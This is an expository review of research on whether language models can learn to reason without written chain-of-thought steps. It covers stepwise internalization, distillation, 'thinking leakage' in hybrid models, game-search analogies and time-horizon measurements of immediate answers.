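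More data, larger models and easier practice problems can partly make up for the lack of written steps in training. GPT-2 Small, which was pretrained, scored 29% on 4-digit numbers after training on ten times as many problems as Bai and colleagues used. Deng and colleagues also cite MathGLM, a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 90% on 5-digit numbers without written steps after training on a mixture of shorter and longer problems.

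*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that the difficulty comes from the notation. If the products of digit pairs are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each part of the calculation depends only on its neighbors. A network with 321 parameters can then multiply by applying a local rule repeatedly. The point is fair for multiplication, but language models receive digits in a row, and a network that applies a rule repeatedly is still working in steps.

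For one task, parity, there is a proof that deleting steps works where training on answers alone should fail. The input is a string of d random bits, and the answer is 1 if a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. This is very hard to learn from answers, because a guess at the subset that is wrong by a single bit predicts the answer no better than chance, so the learner gets no signal that it is getting close. If the training examples also show the running parity after each bit in the hidden subset, each step reveals one more of its members.

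Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, prove that a simplified one-layer transformer learns the task with these steps and can answer every input correctly in one pass after the steps have been deleted one at a time. Training takes time polynomial in d. The proof simplifies a good deal. For example, the network starts with a fixed component that already computes whether a sum is odd or even, so it only has to learn which bits to add up. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies a variant in which padding tokens replace the deleted steps.

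### Word problems and other procedures

Deng and colleagues also tried their method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The steps in their version are short, around 20 tokens per problem. The last column below shows how much of the benefit of writing the steps each model kept after it stopped writing them.

| Model | Answers only | Stepwise internalization | All steps written out | Share of the benefit kept |
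|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |

A model can thus multiply almost perfectly without writing out 246 tokens of working, yet lose a lot of accuracy when it stops writing 20 tokens of working for a word problem. Multiplication follows the same plan every time, so the network can learn one arrangement of products and sums and reuse it. For each word problem, the model has to find a new plan and carry it out in the same pass. The results also show no steady improvement with size, and Phi-3 gained almost nothing even though it had the most to gain.

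Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, used a cruder method on a much larger model, Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat. They had the model answer each question several times by a slow procedure and kept the answers that came out consistently. They then trained the same model further on only the questions and answers, leaving out the intermediate steps from the start.

The paper tests four procedures. In the first, the model rephrases a question before answering it. In the second, it rewrites the prompt to remove misleading or irrelevant material. In the third, it judges which of two responses is better by listing criteria, scoring the responses on each criterion separately and averaging the scores. The fourth is ordinary chain of thought, tested on GSM8K.

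| Task and procedure | Direct answer | With the procedure | Direct answer after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words (rephrasing) | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking coin flips (rephrasing) | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a misleading prompt (rewriting) | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Agreeing with human judges (separate criteria) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K (CoT) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

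The model can't have reached 98% on last letters just by absorbing the procedure, which itself scored only 44.5%. It must also have learned the task from the filtered examples. When Yu and colleagues trained it on its own direct answers, filtered for consistency the same way, it reached 69.5% without the procedure.

The successes were also on tasks that don't need a long chain of dependent results, such as rephrasing a question or ignoring a misleading hint. Judging responses produced the most text, at about 2,100 tokens per comparison, and the distilled model used only four tokens. But the scores on different criteria don't depend on each other, so a network can in principle compute them in parallel.

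The failure on GSM8K shows that a few thousand noisy answers are not enough to teach a model to solve word problems without written steps, but not that a 70-billion-parameter model can't learn to. Yu and colleagues trained on 7,461 questions, while Deng and colleagues had 378,000. Yu and colleagues also used the model's own answers as targets, and about 43% of those were wrong. Mistral 7B, a tenth of the size, reached 38% when Deng and colleagues trained it on answers alone.

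*Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, appears to do much better on GSM8K. It used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models from Alibaba that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. One copy of the model, the teacher, is given a problem and a reasoning trace for it. A second copy, the student, is given only the problem and writes a response. At each token of that response, training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, so the student learns to write as if it had already read the trace.

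On GSM8K, the 4-billion-parameter teacher scored 94% and wrote about 2,300 tokens per problem. The student scored about 92% with nearly 300 tokens, up from 86% with about 260 before this training. The student learned to do without the long preliminary trace, which is useful. But its score is not comparable with the 51% that Mistral 7B reached with no written steps, because nearly 300 tokens is plenty for working through a grade-school problem.

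The same method failed when the answer left no room for working. In graph coloring, the model has to give each point of a network one of a few colors so that no two linked points share a color. The 4-billion-parameter teacher solved 92% of these problems with about 6,000 tokens. The student that had to absorb the entire trace solved 12%, writing about 70 tokens, little more than a list of colors. Students that had to absorb between 30% and 70% of the trace solved 96% to 98%, with about half to two-thirds as many tokens as the teacher.

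### What a model loses along with the steps

Kalwar and colleagues also trained a model on the graph-coloring problems and their solutions, with no traces or teacher. It solved 88.7% of new problems of the same kind using 68 tokens each, so the model could learn to color these graphs directly. But its score fell to 11.4% on similar graphs that needed six colors instead of three or four. On GSM8K it scored zero because it kept writing until it ran out of tokens.

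Training on direct answers can therefore give a model a method that works only on problems like the ones it practiced. Lin and colleagues reported something similar for arithmetic in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025). Ordinary tests don't reveal this limitation, because their problems come from the same source as the training problems. The 99% score on 9-digit multiplication came from such a test, so it doesn't show how the model would handle numbers of other lengths.

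Tsilivis and colleagues measured the effect in a controlled setting. Their tasks mostly involve counting around a circle. The network starts at a position on a dial with n positions, reads 15 to 25 numbers, moves forward by each in turn and reports where it ends up. The researchers ran each setup 30 times and counted a run as a success if the network got more than 95% of final positions right. Four-layer networks failed when trained on answers alone and succeeded when they wrote every position. With stepwise internalization, they often learned to answer directly.

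The researchers then tested the networks on inputs whose total was higher or lower than usual. The dial works the same way on these inputs, so a network that had learned to add and wrap around should be unaffected. Networks that wrote their steps did about as well as on ordinary inputs. Networks that had internalized the steps succeeded much less often, and in the runs the researchers followed closely, accuracy on the unusual inputs fell as they deleted more steps.

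In these experiments, among networks with the same number of parameters, wide ones learned to answer without written steps more often than deep ones, and sometimes a single layer was enough. If the networks did each step in its own layer, deep ones should have been best at learning long procedures. This suggests that the networks combine many inputs in parallel instead of copying the written procedure.

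How easily networks internalize written steps depends on the task, even when the steps look the same. Dials with 11 or 13 positions were harder to internalize than dials with 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest this is because 11 and 13 are prime. A network can count around a dial of 15 by tracking a dial of 3 and a dial of 5 at the same time, since the two results together determine the answer. A dial of 11 can't be split up like this. But a dial of 16 can't either, so this can't be the whole explanation.

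### Starting from a better model

In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) used no written steps and instead made the problems gradually harder. Each problem lists rules such as "If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", but with invented words, so that the model can't rely on what it knows about cats. The model has to give the next step of a proof in a single pass. Usually two chains of rules lead away from the starting point and only one reaches the goal, so the model has to follow them far enough to tell which one does. The number of links it has to follow is called the lookahead.

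The researchers started with short chains and lengthened them whenever the model got 98% right. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, reached 98% on problems with a lookahead of up to 256. When it trained on the full range of lengths from the beginning, it got stuck at about 45%. A network of modest depth can handle a lookahead of 256 because it can combine the links in pairs, like the cup shuffles, in eight rounds.

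A pretrained Qwen3-0.6B needed 117 times less computation to reach a lookahead of 35 than one starting from random weights. For Pythia-1.4B, an older and less heavily pretrained model, pretraining reduced the computation needed to reach a lookahead of 23 by a factor of 53. Pretraining on ordinary text evidently makes unwritten reasoning easier to learn, even in problems made of invented words, so the same deliberate training should get further as pretraining improves.

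It also slows down. Pythia-1.4B spent about 42% of its total training computation on getting from a lookahead of 70 to 75. Huang and colleagues fitted curves to the progress of each model and estimated where it would stop:

| Model | Estimated maximum lookahead |
|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 51 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 235 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, from random weights | 120 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, pretrained | 324 |

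The ceiling rises with size within the Pythia family, but the small Qwen model beats every Pythia model, so size is not the only factor. These estimates are extrapolations, and Pythia-2.8B had only reached 133 when training stopped. The estimates also apply to only one training method, and a better one might raise the ceiling.

Some of the skill transferred to other problems. After training up to a lookahead of 48, Qwen3-1.7B did better on 11 of 14 reasoning benchmarks than the same model trained without the gradual increase, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. The largest gain was 14.3 percentage points, on a test of deduction from written rules. These results come from a single training run, so another run might give a different pattern.

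### When nobody deletes the steps

In all of these experiments, researchers set out to remove the written steps by deleting them, hiding them or rewarding only a direct answer, whereas developers who train a large model on reasoning traces ordinarily leave the steps in. The models were also mostly small, and each learned one narrow kind of task from thousands or millions of similar examples. The results show that training can move some written procedures into a network, but not that this will happen without anyone trying.

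A result from Tsilivis and colleagues hints at how this could happen. They replaced the gradual deletion of steps with a fixed mixture of training examples, in which some showed all the steps, some showed none and the rest showed part of them. Each example also indicated how long its answer would be. A model trained on this mixture could answer directly when the indicated length was one token and write out the full procedure when it was longer. When it wrote out the full procedure, it also did well on unusual inputs, unlike the models trained by gradual deletion.

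Ordinary text is a bit like this. A textbook may work through one example in full, skip two lines in the next, and give only the result of a third. But in the multiplication experiment from the first section, models trained on a mixture of examples with every step and examples with none did not learn to answer directly. The difference may be due to the intermediate lengths, the indication of length, or just counting around a dial being easier than multiplication. Text on the internet has plenty of intermediate lengths but rarely includes advance notice of how many steps will be skipped.

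### Search in board games

Game-playing programs went through this process earlier and on a larger scale. To search, a program tries out possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those and so on, then chooses the move that leads to the best positions. Tsilivis and colleagues treat search as another slow procedure that a network can internalize, and trace the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program.

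The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017. Its network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. It learned by repeating a loop:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations, and this search produces better move probabilities than the network did alone.
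2. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match those from the search and its estimates match who won.
3. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which are therefore stronger than the last ones.

DeepMind's paper on the system, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, also reported that the network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 without search. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. With search, the program reached 5,185, so the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against it. But the network alone was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search and was rated 3,144 when it beat the European champion in 2015, two years earlier.

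Chess networks can also play very well without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer to imitate the position evaluations of Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which describes a similar project, this transformer played at grandmaster level without searching. The network from the second project finds a long king march that the grandmaster Nigel Short once played, which looks like an idea that requires planning many moves ahead. Its developers chose that position as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the network finds such moves.

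But the strongest engines still search. Ruoss and colleagues note that Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero combine search with a network that evaluates positions. Stockfish's network learned from the evaluations of an earlier version of Stockfish. Its developers used the better network to make the engine stronger rather than to reduce how much it searches.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained many networks with a method descended from AlphaGo Zero's and found that a program given ten times as much computation in training could play equally well with roughly a tenth of the computation during the game. At that rate, a program that now considers 1,000 positions per move would need about 1,000 times as much training to play as well while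 considering only one.

Language models also get better results by running their network many times, and training can likewise move some of those results into a single run. If they develop the same way, they will learn to answer many questions directly that earlier models had to reason through in writing, and they will still do better on hard questions when they write out their reasoning.

But language models may well absorb less. Much of a game program's search goes into bad moves, and a better network can rule those out without searching them, whereas most steps in a long calculation are needed. Calculations also require exact answers, while a Go network can play well with a rough estimate of who is ahead. And game programs can practice on endless positions of the same kind, with rules that determine who won. Language models can practice in a similar way on math and programming, but for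 many other tasks nobody can check the answers automatically, and users keep bringing new kinds of problems.

The training also differs. AlphaGo Zero's network learns to predict the move that the search selected, without having to reproduce the search. Training for reasoning models mostly teaches them to write out the steps as well as the answer. The equivalent of the game programs' loop would be to train a model on the final answers from its own long chains of thought, without the chains, and then use the improved model to write the next round of chains. Yu and colleagues tried one round of this, and it didn't work for grade-school math.

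## What large models gain from training on long written reasoning

Ordinary training on reasoning traces doesn't reward immediate answers, but it could still improve them, since a model that has practiced millions of small steps might learn to do several in one forward pass. In several experiments, training on traces raised models' scores with thinking switched off. But most of these models still write out a lot of working in the answer itself, so the scores are weak evidence of what they can do without written reasoning.

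### How traces reach later models

The most direct way to train a model on long written reasoning is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned two existing Qwen models on outputs from R1, its reasoning model from January 2025. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that the resulting models, R1-Distill-Qwen 14B and 32B, were trained on 800,000 examples, of which 600,000 were long reasoning chains.

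A second route is to train a single set of weights to work in two modes, as in Qwen3 and other hybrid reasoning models. In thinking mode, the model writes a long trace inside a marked block and then a solution. In non-thinking mode, the software inserts an empty block and the model goes straight to the solution. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3's developers trained first on traces and then on a mixture of examples with and without them.

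Traces can also end up in pretraining data without anyone adding them deliberately. DeepSeek pretrained the model underlying R1 on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) infers from the large amount of math and code in this data that the model had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces. Measuring their effect would require pretraining the model again without them, which is expensive.

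There is a simple reason to doubt that fine-tuning on traces teaches a model to answer at once. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference*, write out what the training does. For a problem x, a trace t and an answer a, it raises the probability

P(t, a | x) = P(t | x) × P(a | t, x).

The first factor covers writing the trace, and the second covers answering after reading it. In non-thinking mode the trace is empty, so the model draws its answer from P(a | x, t = ∅). This training never optimizes that probability directly, so any improvement in it must be a side effect.

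### Answers that still contain the working

Wu and colleagues looked for that side effect by fine-tuning Qwen3 models on 100,000 math problems with traces and then testing them in non-thinking mode. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy and average output length.

| Test | Non-thinking, before training | Non-thinking, after training | Thinking, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
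| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 89.9%, 245 tokens | 93.0%, 241 tokens | 94.2%, 2,020 tokens |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 93.2%, 1,096 tokens | 96.6%, 1,358 tokens | 98.0%, 4,894 tokens |
| Olympiad problems | 65.5%, 2,081 tokens | 76.0%, 3,134 tokens | 81.4%, 10,454 tokens |
| AIME 2024 (a hard US contest) | 50.0%, 3,581 tokens | 76.6%, 7,961 tokens | 80.0%, 13,173 tokens |

The scores in the last three rows are high partly because a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, with four attempts per problem on MATH-500 and the Olympiad problems and 16 on AIME. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16.

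The AIME row doesn't support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the model has internalized the reasoning and carries it out silently. The model solved eight more of the 30 problems, but its answers more than doubled in length, to about 8,000 tokens. At that length, the model is writing a chain of thought, even if the mode's name suggests otherwise. Words such as "wait" and "check" also rose from about 5 per problem to 34.

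Wu and colleagues also added examples without traces to the training data, which cut the average AIME answer to 1,642 tokens. The score fell to 43.3%, lower than before any training. They suspect that such examples make the model go back to answering without reasoning. That fits the simpler explanation that the model did its reasoning in the text, and lost that reasoning when its answers got shorter.

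The model got about 40 more of the 1,319 GSM8K problems right while its answers stayed the same length, so length can't explain the gain. The traces seem to be responsible, because the score was only 90.0% when the researchers trained on the same data with the reasoning removed. In another run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, on a mixture of examples with and without traces. Its direct score on GSM8K rose from 80.8% to 88.4%, while its answers grew only from 278 to 310 tokens.

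So training on traces can help a model perform better with the same amount of written reasoning, perhaps because it makes fewer mistakes in each step or takes somewhat larger steps. But both models could still write out their steps, so neither result shows that they could manage without writing them.

Wang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training three copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 80,000 examples each. One copy was trained only on reasoning traces, one only on ordinary solutions without traces, and one on a mixture. On MATH-500, the copy trained on ordinary solutions scored 53.1% with an average of 430 tokens per answer. The mixed copy, in non-thinking mode, scored 77.4% with an average of 2,971 tokens. It scored 24 percentage points higher, but its answers were about seven times as long, and about two-thirds as long as those from the copy trained only on traces.

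The advantage was much smaller when the answers stayed short. In one such run, Wang and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 examples, with the traces and the ordinary solutions taken from different problems. The model scored 61% in non-thinking mode with 942 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not had this training, scored 60% with about 700.

Released models also write out reasoning in non-thinking mode. Wang and colleagues used another language model to classify the non-thinking answers of three Qwen3 models, and 92% to 100% were classified as containing written reasoning. In one answer to an AIME geometry problem, Qwen3-8B went through numbered steps, wrote "Wait — this is not correct" and finished with 51. In thinking mode it got the right answer, 113. A hybrid model's non-thinking score therefore reflects shorter written reasoning, and it means little unless answer length is reported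 too.

### Reinforcement learning with the thinking switched off

Developers also use RL to improve the non-thinking mode, hoping for better answers with little compute. To study where the improvement comes from, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2026) trained three Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode with GRPO, a common RL method. In GRPO, the model answers each problem several times, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

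On 90 AIME problems, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 17% to 43%, while its average answer grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. The number of words and phrases that signal checking or rethinking rose from 1.3 to 13 per answer. The original model scored 74% in thinking mode.

This could mean that RL taught the model new ways to solve problems, which happened to need more text. Zhu and colleagues argue that the model was mostly returning to what it already did in thinking mode, which they call thinking leakage. They tested this by changing the model's weights and activations.

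In the first test, they exaggerated the effect of training by scaling up the change it made to the weights, from W₀ + ΔW to W₀ + cΔW with c greater than 1. At c = 3, in 51% of its answers, the model wrote the marker that closes a thinking block. The prompt had already closed the block, the reward didn't depend on the marker, and the original model had never written it in 1,260 non-thinking answers. The marker also appeared about where it would in thinking mode, after roughly 91% of the text. Accuracy rose to as much as 72% at some values of c, but stayed below the 74% that the original model reached by thinking.

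In the second test, they found eight directions in each layer's activations that separate the two modes in the original model. As the trained model wrote its answers, they replaced its values along those directions with the original model's values. This removed 75% of the improvement.

Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, found something similar in three models and with three training methods. They used a single direction, v, which is the difference between a model's average activations in thinking mode and in non-thinking mode. To push an untrained model toward thinking, they added a multiple of v to its activations at every token:

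h ← h + αv

At the best value of α, this gave the untrained models 92% to 110% of the accuracy gain from the best training run. These models had learned nothing new, so they must already have had the ability.

Liu and Honavar also did the reverse, subtracting the movement along v that training had produced in the models. In the nine models that had improved and moved toward thinking, this removed 54.5% of the gain on average. Two other models had become worse in training and moved away from thinking. Reversing that movement improved them, which suggests that changing the activations doesn't simply damage a model. Overall, Liu and Honavar estimate that between 42% and 79% of each gain depends on leakage.

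The rest of the gain may come from improvements in the written steps, or from parts of the thinking mode that a single direction doesn't capture. It isn't evidence of internalization either, because these models still wrote out their solutions.

Zhu and colleagues also suggest that this happens because, among several answers to the same problem, the ones GRPO favors tend to look more like thinking. The reward is for correct answers, but training on it also moves the model toward writing out more of its reasoning, so developers who want short answers have to ask for them separately.

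RL on full traces may do more than make them longer. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answers that two reasoning models reached in their traces before and after RL. More accurate first answers added 7.7 percentage points to the 7-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy and 4.6 to the 32-billion-parameter model's, while the checking that followed added only 0.1 and 0.3. A model has already written some of its working by the time it reaches a first answer, so these gains need not come from unwritten reasoning. The result suggests that developers could cut much of the text after the first answer even if the model has internalized nothing.

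### Skipping the thinking block

The best-known claim that reasoning models don't need their traces comes from Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. They filled in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's thinking block with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," and had the model continue from there. They compared this method, which they call NoThinking, with the model's normal behavior on seven sets of math, programming and theorem-proving problems.

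On the two theorem-proving sets, NoThinking did about as well as normal thinking while using less than a third of the tokens. On the other sets, it did worse when the model had one attempt per problem but caught up when the model had many attempts and only one had to succeed.

NoThinking also did better when both methods had a small token budget. With about 700 tokens per problem on AMC 2023, another US math contest, it scored 51.3%, compared with 28.9% for normal thinking. This setup favors NoThinking, because if a model is still thinking when the budget runs out, the software interrupts it and makes it answer immediately.

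The study shows that a model can often do without the long search in which it tries approaches, backtracks and checks its work. But the model still writes a step-by-step solution after the dummy block and before the final answer, so the study doesn't show that it can do without written steps. In theorem proving, the answer is itself a formal proof, so the model has to write the steps.

Ma and colleagues also tested Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B but was not built as a reasoning model. Even with its thinking block skipped, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did much better on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a programming test. On AMC 2023 and a set of Olympiad problems, the difference disappeared with enough attempts. AIME 2025 was new at the time, so the models are unlikely to have memorized its problems. These results are reasonable evidence that learning from R1's traces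 improves the solutions a model writes outside its thinking block, although some of the improvement may come from writing more, as with the hybrid models.

*Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes cases in which a model given an empty thinking block still reasons in its answer, sometimes adding a second end-of-thinking marker when it finishes.

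### What asking for steps adds

Another kind of evidence is how much a model improves when the prompt asks for a chain of thought. In 2022, Wei and colleagues introduced prompts with worked examples, and Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" was enough without examples. Models of that time tended to give only the final answer unless asked for more, so the benefit of the prompt was a fair measure of how much written steps helped.

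Today the two can be very different. Suppose a model gets 90% of problems right when it writes its steps and 40% when it answers at once. If it never writes steps unless asked, asking adds 50 percentage points. If it writes them unasked on 90% of problems, its score without the prompt is already 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%, and asking adds only 5 points. In general,

benefit of asking = (1 − p) × (accuracy with steps − accuracy without),

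where p is the share of problems on which the model writes steps anyway. (This assumes that those problems are no harder or easier than the rest.) The benefit can fall to zero because p has risen to 1, even if the model is no better at answering directly than it ever was.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for three 2024 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The "Problem only" column gives the GSM8K score when the prompt contained only the problem.

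| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (general-purpose) | 67.3% | 81.4% | 14.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (general-purpose, stronger at reasoning) | 88.6% | 90.9% | 2.3 points |
| Mathstral-7B (specialized in math) | 83.8% | 86.1% | 2.3 points |

Putting worked examples in the prompt, the original form of the technique, lowered Mathstral's score. It scored at most 74.2% with examples from the GSM8K training set. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating another style distracts a model that already has its own way of laying out a solution.

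One of their problems asks how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks after a spill. Given only the problem, Mathstral works through it in numbered steps and gets the correct answer, 15 liters. Llama starts with "16 liters" and then explains. It reaches 15 during the explanation but still goes on to give reasons for 16. Asking for steps helps Llama here because the working then comes before the answer, so the model can use it to answer. Mathstral writes out steps without being asked, so it has less to gain from the request.

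The small benefits for Mathstral and Qwen are therefore evidence about the models' tendency to write out their reasoning, not their need to do so. Pushkin and colleagues let the models write as much as they liked in every condition, so their results don't show how the models would do without written steps. The study also used only one set of fairly easy problems.

### What a direct test would need

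The idea that distillation will make models stop needing written reasoning rests mainly on the claim that ordinary training on reasoning makes written steps less necessary. Direct tests of this claim appear to be scarce. Such a test would compare a base model with two copies, one fine-tuned on reasoning traces and one trained with RL, and make each give the answer to new problems as its first token. If the copies did better than the base model, the training would have made written steps less necessary.

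*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares base, RL-trained and distilled versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Given many attempts, the distilled version solved clearly more problems than the base model, which suggests that it learned something new from its teacher. The study concludes that RL mostly stays within what the base model could already do. All the models wrote out their reasoning, but if the results carry over to immediate answers, distillation is more likely than RL to improve them.

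*Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) fine-tuned two models that take both images and text on reasoning traces with three stages, then tested them with a prompt that didn't mention the stages. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 7.6 percentage points, which the paper attributes to internalized reasoning. But the models may still have written out the stages, because they had just been trained to do so, so the result has the same weakness as the non-thinking scores.

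*Reasoning Theater* (2026) interrupts four R1-Distill models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, at different points in their reasoning traces on a multiple-choice knowledge test and makes them answer immediately. At the start of the trace, the 32-billion-parameter model was no more accurate than the 14-billion-parameter one. However, this compares models of different sizes, not the same model before and after training on traces.

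The same experiments illustrate Ward and colleagues' warning that models used to reasoning at length may underperform when they must answer at once. When forced to answer, the two smallest models did worse than a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's activations. Training on long traces could therefore make a model better at working out answers internally and still lower its score on immediate answers. A fair test would first give every version the same brief practice at answering in one token. It would also need another copy of the base model, trained on the same problems without the traces, to separate the effect of the reasoning from that of extra practice.

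OpenAI found that reasoning without CoT improves with better pretraining. Written reasoning may still contribute to that improvement, because pretraining data can contain reasoning traces too. If a base model has already been trained on many worked solutions, comparing it with a copy fine-tuned on traces would show only the effect of the additional traces.

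## Measuring how much models can do without written reasoning

Researchers can measure how well each new model does when it must answer without written reasoning, even if they don't know which part of training produces this ability. Accuracy scores depend heavily on the choice of test, so several groups have instead used a time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

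### From success rates to a time horizon

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure for AI agents that do software tasks and can write as much reasoning as they like. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of each task by how long human experts need for it. The version without written reasoning works like this:

1. Collect tasks of varying difficulty and find out how long people take over each.
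2. Give the model each task and make it answer immediately. For example, the prompt can forbid any explanation and end with "Answer:", so that the next token is already part of the answer.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. Find the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic one:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t))

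Here t is the time a human takes in minutes, a sets the chance of success on one-minute tasks, and b sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when a = b log₂ t, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

The table shows invented results for two models.

| Human time | 1 min | 2 min | 4 min | 8 min | 16 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A solves | 80% | 57% | 31% | 13% | 5% |
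| Model B solves | 92% | 80% | 57% | 31% | 13% |

Model A's odds of success are 4 to 1 on one-minute tasks and fall to a third each time task length doubles. That makes a = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and b = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so model A's horizon is 2^(a/b) ≈ 2^1.26, or about 2.4 minutes. Model B does as well on tasks of any length as model A does on tasks half as long, so model B's horizon is twice as long, about 4.8 minutes.

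To double its horizon in this example, a model has to raise its score on two-minute tasks from 57% to 80%. But suppose model C solves 60% of one-minute tasks, and its odds of success fall by only a fifth each time task length doubles. Its horizon is 3.5 minutes, and that would double if its score on one-minute tasks rose to just 65% and its odds rose by the same proportion at other lengths. When success depends only weakly on how long tasks take humans, the curve is flat, so small errors in the scores cause large errors in the horizon.

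A model with a three-minute horizon also can't necessarily do everything a person can do in under three minutes. METR (2026) finds that horizons for math are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter.

### Immediate answers to competition math

Ryan Greenblatt applied the method to competition math in December 2025. He first had to find problems that the models had not memorized. On problems from three well-known sources, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% of answers right without written reasoning, and it did no worse on harder problems than on easier ones. A model that works out its answers should do worse on harder problems, so Greenblatt took the lack of a drop as strong evidence of contamination.

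*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes the replacement, a set of 907 mostly easy problems. About 600 come from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school contest, and most of the others from little-known Hungarian contests. Models' success rates fell smoothly as difficulty rose. Greenblatt suspects that most of the problems are in the models' pretraining data, so memorization may still have helped somewhat, though the answers probably don't appear next to the problems.

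The prompt showed the model ten problems with bare answers, then asked for a number and nothing else. These are the scores of some of the models:

| Model | Year | Solved with an immediate answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 19% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 2024 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 45% |
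| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 47% |

Opus 4.5 solved 91% of the problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, about twice as many as it solved without writing any. Scores without written reasoning also differ a lot between developers. Anthropic's score more than doubled between Opus 3 and Opus 4.5, while OpenAI's rose by only four points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B, scored 28% and 32%, ahead of every OpenAI model in the table.

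To turn the scores into a time horizon, Greenblatt needed to know how long people take to solve these problems. Nobody had measured this, so Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME contest, a strong high-school student. Using these estimates, Greenblatt put Opus 4.5's own horizon at about 3.5 minutes.

Repeating each problem five times in the prompt helps a little, and with that repetition Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems with estimated times of three to four minutes. For example, it correctly calculated the number of ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs (7 × 5 × 3 = 105), but it got the number of three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 wrong. There are eight, and the obvious way to find them is to check each possible first digit in turn.

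If the estimated times are all too long by the same factor, the horizon is also too long by that factor, but the growth from one model to the next is unaffected. The growth estimate is wrong only if the factor differs between short and long problems.

### A trend from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5

In June 2026, Ward and colleagues, including Greenblatt, extended the method well beyond math in a paper called *Think Fast*. They tested 14 leading models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover math, code, general knowledge, puzzles, using software tools and some skills relevant to safety, such as spotting sabotage in code.

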